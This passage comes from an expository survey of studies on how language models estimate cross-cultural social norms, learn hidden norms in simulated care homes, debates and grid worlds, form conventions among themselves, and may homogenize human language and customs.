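| Second model | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third model | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first model puts the societies in the right order but makes them too similar. The second makes the differences large enough but mixes up A and B. The third makes both mistakes, and so did all four real models. The next table gives their results, averaged over the scenarios or societies.

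| Model | Size of differences between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Every model estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Chance variation in small samples makes societies look more different than they are, but correcting for it raised the ratio of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. A similar correction raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40, which is still weak.

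The high correlations within societies can make a model seem well informed about a country even when it has learned little about that country. Because the situation matters so much, a model could give the same sensible answers for all 90 societies and still do well in most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error but also the weakest correlation across societies. A developer who finds a model's predictions accurate in one country has therefore learned very little about whether it can distinguish that country's norms from its neighbours'.

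The models were much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate on behaviours that survey participants often called vulgar. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour. That seems plausible, since a travel guide is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper on the bus. But the study covered only 15 behaviours, so the cause could be something else that kissing and flirting have in common.

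Errors were also smaller for more developed societies. Those societies' norms were closer to the world average, and their ratings varied more between scenarios. When the researchers accounted for these two properties, most or all of the link with development disappeared. The smaller errors may therefore not reflect a bias towards rich countries, but variation between scenarios is so closely correlated with development that the analysis can't cleanly separate the two.

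### Changing the prompt

The researchers had written their prompts in English, so they tried local languages for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The estimated differences grew more noticeably, but they were not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated differences grew from 0.41 to 0.82 times the size of the measured ones, while its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Part of the increase may therefore reflect how a language affects a model's use of the scale, rather than the model's information about the society. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

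Rewording the request to ask directly how appropriate the behaviour was in a society, or to use a scale from 0 to 100, did not change the main results. Neither did asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the sample.

When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness. Someone in Accra who asks an assistant about manners without mentioning Ghana may therefore get advice based on the model's picture of American norms, which doesn't describe Americans especially well either.

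The study can't establish why the models' ratings differ too little between societies. The models may have learned little about most societies, the prompts may have failed to draw out what they learned, or the models may be bad at converting it into numerical ratings. Avoidance of extreme ratings alone doesn't explain the result, because the models rated scenarios within a society further apart than people did. The reason matters to developers because a better prompt can't draw out information that a model never learned.

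Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also describe earlier tests of related knowledge. Ramezani and Xu (2023) looked at contested moral issues such as divorce, and Tao and colleagues (2024) at broad cultural values. *NormAd* (2025) tested judgements of etiquette in 75 countries. In these tests too, performance varied with the culture, and telling a model which country or culture to represent did not reliably make it accurate. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026) found that using the local language does not necessarily overcome a model's cultural defaults. Because these tests used different questions, the weak results are unlikely to be peculiar to one survey.

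Models are even less reliable about change over time. A survey about twenty years earlier had collected ratings of 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies. Norms had generally become more permissive since then, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The researchers also asked the models to estimate the earlier ratings, and checked whether they got the direction of each change right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did for 65% of the scenarios. The other three did for 46 to 52%, which is worse than always guessing that a norm had become more permissive (56%).

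### Choosing the reference community

Even a perfect estimate of a country's average might be the wrong measure to use. Suppose half the passengers on a city's buses rate eating a hot meal on board at 2 out of 10, and the other half rate it at 8. The average is 5, which describes neither group. If the disapproving group grows to 70% of passengers, the average falls to 3.8 without anyone changing their mind. A program that tells people to go ahead whenever the average is at least 5 would then change its advice.

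One option is to use the national average. This makes sense where everyone has to follow the same rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, and data is easiest to find for whole countries. But a national average can hide differences within a country. Ziems and colleagues call the country a "proxy" for regional cultural differences, and their Cambodian example shows the problem. Cambodian families in the United States may well honour their ancestors at New Year, but the average American rating would be a poor guide to what those families expect. The Global Study would not reveal such groups either, because it had a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society, many of them from students.

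The local group's ratings suit most etiquette better, because the people nearby are the ones affected, for example by the smell of food. However, passengers from both groups ride the same bus. A program that guessed who was on board might judge people by their clothes or skin colour, and would sometimes be wrong. Following local opinion can also do serious harm, as it would if the landlord turned away Roma tenants because the neighbours objected.

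The user could instead choose which community's norms apply. A man visiting his wife's family for the first time can name their community and ask what they will expect of him at dinner. That works well because he wants to please them and knows who they are. But a hungry passenger has every reason to choose the group that rates his meal an 8.

A program could also report the range of views and say that about half the passengers would mind. This is the most accurate answer, and someone deciding whether to eat may find it more useful than a rating of 5. But it requires data about groups within countries, and models that underestimate the differences between countries may do no better with the differences within them. A robot that serves meals on the bus would still have to either serve one or refuse.

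The best choice of reference community depends on what the answer is for. When people need to coordinate, it is everyone who has to act together, and for manners it is usually the people present. When an act could seriously harm someone, no choice of community is enough, because a community's acceptance doesn't make the harm right. Nissenbaum's question about whose interests a practice affects is a better starting point than geography. Ziems and colleagues similarly recommend giving the people affected by a norm the power to check how a collection records it.

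On the bus, the people affected include passengers who feel sick at the smell of food and a passenger with diabetes who needs to eat. Asking them would reveal reasons that the ratings of 2 and 8 leave out, and the bus company could use those reasons to write a rule, such as allowing only cold food. Some passengers would still disagree, but they would know who made the rule and could ask the company to change it, which they could not do with an average.

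## How machines learn norms by taking part, and how they change them

If the bus company decides to allow only cold food from Monday, a program trained last year can't have learned the rule from its training text. It can read the notice on the bus, but many norms are never written down. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot on its first day in a care home, where people have expectations about where to walk in the common room, when to change the television channel and how to line up for snacks. New staff learn these things by watching others and noticing who gets corrected.

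Good judgement can help a robot follow some norms but not others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) contrasts fixed rules, which can't anticipate every situation, with trained judgement, which should in principle cope better with change. That is plausible when a norm has a purpose that a program can work out, such as sparing passengers the smell of hot food. But judgement doesn't help with an arbitrary norm, because the robot can't work out that the snack queue starts at the window by thinking about the residents' interests. It also needs normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and act on them, including unfamiliar ones.

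### What one reprimand shows

Suppose the robot sees twenty people enter the common room by the left-hand door. There may be a rule about it, or that door may just be more convenient. If each person would use it with a probability of 0.95 in either case, the probability that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under both explanations, so the robot has no evidence about which is correct.

Then a visitor uses the right-hand door and a nurse tells her off. Suppose that someone who departs from the pattern gets a reprimand with a probability of 0.3 if there is a rule and 0.01 if there is only a habit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

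$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{reprimand})}{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{reprimand})} = \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{habit})} \times \frac{0.3}{0.01}$$

The reprimand is 30 times as likely if there is a rule as if there is none. If the robot had put the chance of a rule at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the reprimand raises the odds to 30 to 9, which makes a rule 77% likely.

Silence is much weaker evidence than a reprimand. If nobody had objected to the visitor, the second fraction would have been 0.7/0.99, and the chance of a rule would have fallen only from 10% to 7%. It takes about ten unpunished departures to cancel one reprimand.

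The reprimand also doesn't show which rule the visitor broke. If she was carrying a hot drink, the nurse may have objected to the drink. This is a practical form of the rule-following problem. The robot can make progress by waiting to see whether anyone objects when somebody brings a hot drink through the left-hand door.

Conduct alone can be good evidence of a rule if people give something up to act that way. Suppose the right-hand door is more convenient, so that people would use the left-hand door only half the time without a rule, but 95% of the time with one. Seeing twenty people use the left-hand door then favours a rule by (0.95/0.5)²⁰, or about 376,000 to 1. This assumes that each person chose independently. The evidence is far weaker if they were following one another.

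### Inferring rules from conduct

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that learn norms by noticing when others seem to act against their own interests. The agents live on a grid and earn rewards by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and when the river is polluted, so everyone does badly if the agents strip the orchards and leave the river polluted.

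A norm in this model is a function that returns 1 if an agent's past conduct breaks it and 0 if it doesn't. Some norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a square with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline. For example, an agent in the cleaner role that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

A learner considers 68 possible norms and starts out thinking each one unlikely. Whenever it sees another agent take an action *a*, it updates its belief in each norm *v* separately:

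$$P_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \pi(a \mid v) \times P_{\text{old}}(v)$$

Here π(*a* | *v*) is the probability that an agent who wants apples but obeys *v* would take action *a*. If an agent passes by apples it could easily eat, a norm against taking them becomes more likely. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly follows them. This assumption isn't always true, but with it the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the norms.

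In one experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. It acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real.

Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, since a river that is more than 40% polluted is also more than 30% polluted. Others arose by coincidence. Cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and learners concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Learners also tended to miss the farmers' real duty to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so learners doubted that the duty existed.

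The experiments contained no sanctions, though Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction gives others evidence of a norm as well as a motive to comply. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner could have corrected the mistake about payment. If someone had moved about beside a filthy river and nobody had minded, there would have been less evidence for the imaginary prohibition.

The researchers also let agents die and replaced them with new ones that had to learn the norms from scratch. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a new cleaner could learn only from the one other cleaner. Agents that were unsure of the norms also changed which ones they followed every ten steps, and often abandoned a duty halfway through.

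When the researchers put three learners together with no existing norms, the learners came to agree on some. One learner would act on a guess that a norm existed, and the others would treat its behavior as evidence that the norm did exist. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose.

### Why pointless rules can be useful

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such norms "silly rules". Members of a group may care deeply about a silly rule, such as a dress code, but following it doesn't directly benefit other people, whereas following an important rule, such as a speed limit, does.

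The paper's main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a fire and use only dark ones. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows but used only 9, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man made much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mocked him. A program that watched the Awá and copied only what makes an arrow fly would leave out the conventions on length and feather color that the others mocked him for ignoring.

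Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model based on Hadfield and Weingast's account of joint punishment to explain how silly rules can help a group. In each encounter, one member is the potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it, but gains and loses nothing if the rule is silly. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers, but nobody knows the exact share.

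Encounters under silly rules let members find out who punishes without risking a loss. If silly rules govern 90% of encounters, a member sees ten bystanders for every important encounter instead of one. Suppose she starts by estimating, with little confidence, that 60% of bystanders are punishers, as if she had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If the first bystander she meets doesn't punish, her estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and staying in the group no longer looks worthwhile. If she has already seen six punishers and four non-punishers under silly rules, another non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 7.2/13, or 55%.

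The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members in each of several conditions. In one, members had lost confidence in the group, although 60% of them were still punishers. When punishers gave up little by showing that they would punish, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the share of punishers really had fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members. When members already had good reason to be confident that 60% would punish, silly rules only made them worse off.

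The model assumes that a member punishes either every violation or none, so an observer can infer from how people enforce a dress code whether they would also act against a thief. In a real village, people may gossip about a neighbour's clothes but do nothing when he hits his wife. A newcomer who saw the dress code well enforced there would be wrongly confident that others would protect her. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and finds that silly rules help them learn both to comply and to punish.

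A machine needs to tell the two kinds of rule apart when it can't follow them all. A care robot hurrying to a resident who has fallen should cut through the snack queue, but it shouldn't knock anyone over. If it had learned only that people object to both actions, it might treat them as equally serious.

### A newcomer to a debate

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn silly rules by joining a group. They wrote 48 norms that a model was unlikely to have seen as social rules. Some required a symbol or phrase, such as a lightning-bolt emoji or a greeting at the start, and others an invented word, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

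In each test, Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, joined two copies of GPT-5 nano that already knew the norm and followed it. The three models discussed difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The newcomer did better when it could read the others' reasoning, but they replied only "No response" if its last message broke the norm. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often over the course of 50 questions.

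A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates hardly ever learned the norm. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, far fewer than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. A newcomer that used a Claude Sonnet model also largely failed to follow the norms, so the small size of the usual newcomer can't fully explain the failure.

Nobody had told this newcomer that there was a norm, though. It had only been instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. A person in that position might also try better arguments before trying a lightning bolt. The result shows that models don't readily suspect a hidden rule, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could find one if they knew to look.

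Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model, often a stronger one, edited the newcomer's message before it went out. They tried four designs:

- Direct editing makes the message resemble the others' messages without stating a rule.
- Infer and edit first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- The contrastive design compares messages that got an answer with messages that didn't.
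- The theory-of-mind design keeps notes on what each member seems to believe and expect.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct editing was the most reliable, following the norm about 61% of the time. Inferring a rule first worked 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the best editor, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the design. The contrastive module's prompt, for instance, says there is a hidden norm and that it may involve required words or symbols.

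Modules did best with norms that needed one small change, which they followed 61% of the time on average. They followed norms about an exact number of words only 17% of the time. This ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the paper's breakdown by norm gives lower rates for some of the same norms. Small differences in wording could also matter more than the rule itself. The choice of nonsense word should not affect a general ability to learn rules, but with direct editing by Qwen3 8B, the newcomer followed a norm to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time and the same norm with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

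### Copying too much

In another experiment, the two established members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The norm might require a lightning bolt, while individual members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. One module wrote down a rule that required all four. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which take account of refusals, copied the habits somewhat less, but still often.

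Copying everything is reasonable as long as it has no downside, since a newcomer who leaves out a required feature won't get the answer that using all four would get her. But she could often learn without risk that a feature isn't required. If one member never uses a star and the other still shares reasoning with him, the star can't be required.

Wynn and colleagues therefore gave the newcomer a reason not to copy. They limited its messages to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when they have to give something up to do so. The models' accuracy and their compliance with the norm both fell steeply under nearly every design, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B as the editor.

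The researchers conclude that the models kept copying to their own detriment. That is likely, because the modules that had copied most before tended to show the largest falls in accuracy and compliance. But these falls are indirect evidence, since messages full of sonnets may also make the real norm harder to spot. The number of sonnets the newcomer wrote would be a better measure.

### Learning where to stand

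In NormGym, the newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café, a shop or another public place, along with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Each of the 50 hidden norms restricts how it may reach them, by setting where agents may go, the order in which they may act, the shape of a queue, or which group may use which seats. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete the move, but a red X marks it for one step where everyone can see.

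The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its conclusion. Li and colleagues then test it in new episodes without letting it revise that conclusion. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals and never breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Goals reached | Successful tests, same layout | Successful tests, new layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
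| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 100% | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it, as the gap between its two results shows. The smaller models succeeded in at most 4% of tests. The human figure of 88% shows that people can learn most of the norms, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm, and the figure counts only the best of them.

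The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X, but the model kept the inferred rule until it received a penalty itself.

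The design explains part of this failure. The model's record of violations was permanent, but its record of everything else covered only the last ten steps, so it would have held about 30 of those moves at a time. That should still have been enough evidence, because even if the model had assumed that only three in ten violations draw a penalty, as with the nurse in the care home, 30 unpunished moves would have counted against its belief by about 33,000 to 1. The short record also can't explain why the models learned less from others' violations than from their own, because the permanent record included both.

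Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate on norms it hadn't trained on rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from what other agents did.

### Comparing the two tests

The two studies' findings on copying seem to conflict. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and still scored perfectly on six of the eight. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers copied such habits constantly.

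| | Reading the Room | NormGym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model tested for copying | Gemma-3 4B, with another model editing its messages | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sanction | Refusal to answer a whole message | Red X on the agent, straight after the move |
| Sanctions on others | Hardly any, since the others all comply | Visible to everyone |
| Norms in the copying test | Norms of several kinds, with mixed success | Eight that the model had already mastered |

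Any of these differences could explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debates. It also had clearer evidence, because a red X marks one move, while a refusal could be a response to anything in a long message. Since Li and colleagues tested only norms that the model had already mastered, their result doesn't show how it would treat an irrelevant habit when it was struggling to find the norm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the strongest models into the debates, or replace the red X with silence.

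Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Both conclude that current models learn less from other agents than they could. Learning norms in real communities is harder in some ways, because sanctions are often late, mild or mistaken, but it is easier in that a newcomer can ask what the norms are.

Neither study tests whether a model can detect that a norm has lapsed. In the care home, one reprimand counts as much as ten unpunished violations. A robot that had seen five reprimands about the door would need to see about fifty unpunished violations to offset them. It could adapt faster by giving less weight to old evidence, but it might then forget norms that rarely apply, such as what people must do when the fire alarm rings, just as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents lost their obligations.

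### Conventions among machines

Language models can also form conventions that no person gave them. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly drew random pairs of models from groups of at least 24 and asked each model to choose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a short list. The two models gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each had access only to its own recent encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group, yet the whole group generally settled on one name.

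Some names became standard more often than others, even when a single model with no history showed no preference between them. A slight tendency in how models respond to a match or a mismatch can grow over repeated interactions, which testing one model at a time would not reveal. A small group of models that always used a different name could sometimes get all the others to switch to it.

These names are conventions in roughly Lewis's sense, since any name would work as long as the others used it. The scoring already penalized mismatches, so nobody had to disapprove of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about norms that models have an incentive to break, such as taking turns with a scarce resource.

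### From models back to people

Models could also affect the norms people follow among themselves. One argument is that they narrow the range of what people read and write. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models overproduce the most common patterns in their training text and lose the rare ones, and that training on people's preferences narrows the range further. Rios-Sialer calls this pull towards common patterns "normativity", though the term here refers to what is usual, not what anyone requires.

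Rios-Sialer illustrates this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, for a love story about a nurse. By default, it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening referred to the nurse as a man, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Sometimes the model began with a nurse "and his partner" but then made the nurse a woman. A single prompt to a single model is weak evidence about models in general, and it doesn't show that readers of such stories change their expectations of nurses.

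Liapis and Panagopoulos describe how model output could change a community's usage. A model produces a phrase, people choose it over the alternatives, and others reuse it until it becomes part of the language everyone encounters. Later models may learn from that language too, but the change doesn't depend on retraining. Since language changes anyway, Liapis and Panagopoulos insist on comparing the result with how usage would have changed without the models.

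The best measurements concern the first steps. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Another estimate they cite is that models helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by the end of that year. A preprint they cite reports that words typical of models have become more common in unscripted speech, and that people pick up a chatbot's words after brief exposure. In other experiments, stories written with ideas from a model were rated more creative but were more alike, and writing suggestions moved Indian participants' style towards Western writing.

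Most of the experiments on assisted writing lasted a single session, and frequent use alone doesn't make a wording a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos don't claim that any phrase from a model has become one yet. In the closest case they mention, "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints after people publicised it as a typical ChatGPT word. Writers may have started to treat it as a fault.

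The larger claims about long-term effects are conjectures. Small changes could add up if they last. Suppose that each year, phrases common in models' output replace 5% of a field's remaining original phrases, and none change back. After ten years, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the originals would be gone. But people do drop phrases, as they did with "delve", and nobody has measured how many stay. Because millions of people use the same few models, the models' output may push usage in one direction, whereas separate human inventions would partly cancel out.

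The idea that models will change norms of conduct, and not just of language, is also a conjecture. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that models understate the differences between societies' everyday norms by more than half. If many people in Accra took a model's advice about manners, the real differences might shrink towards those the model describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules could make it harder for people to see whether their neighbours still enforce any rules. Self-driving cars might have this effect on a motorway, though the researchers leave the question open.

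Researchers would need to interpret even a well-measured change. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between people who change their values after reconsidering what matters and people whose values drift under outside pressure. A record of preferences would look the same in both cases. They propose that AI systems also represent people's reasons, but acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. If young people in Accra gave up a local custom, a researcher would have to ask them why, and whether they had ever heard anyone defend it.
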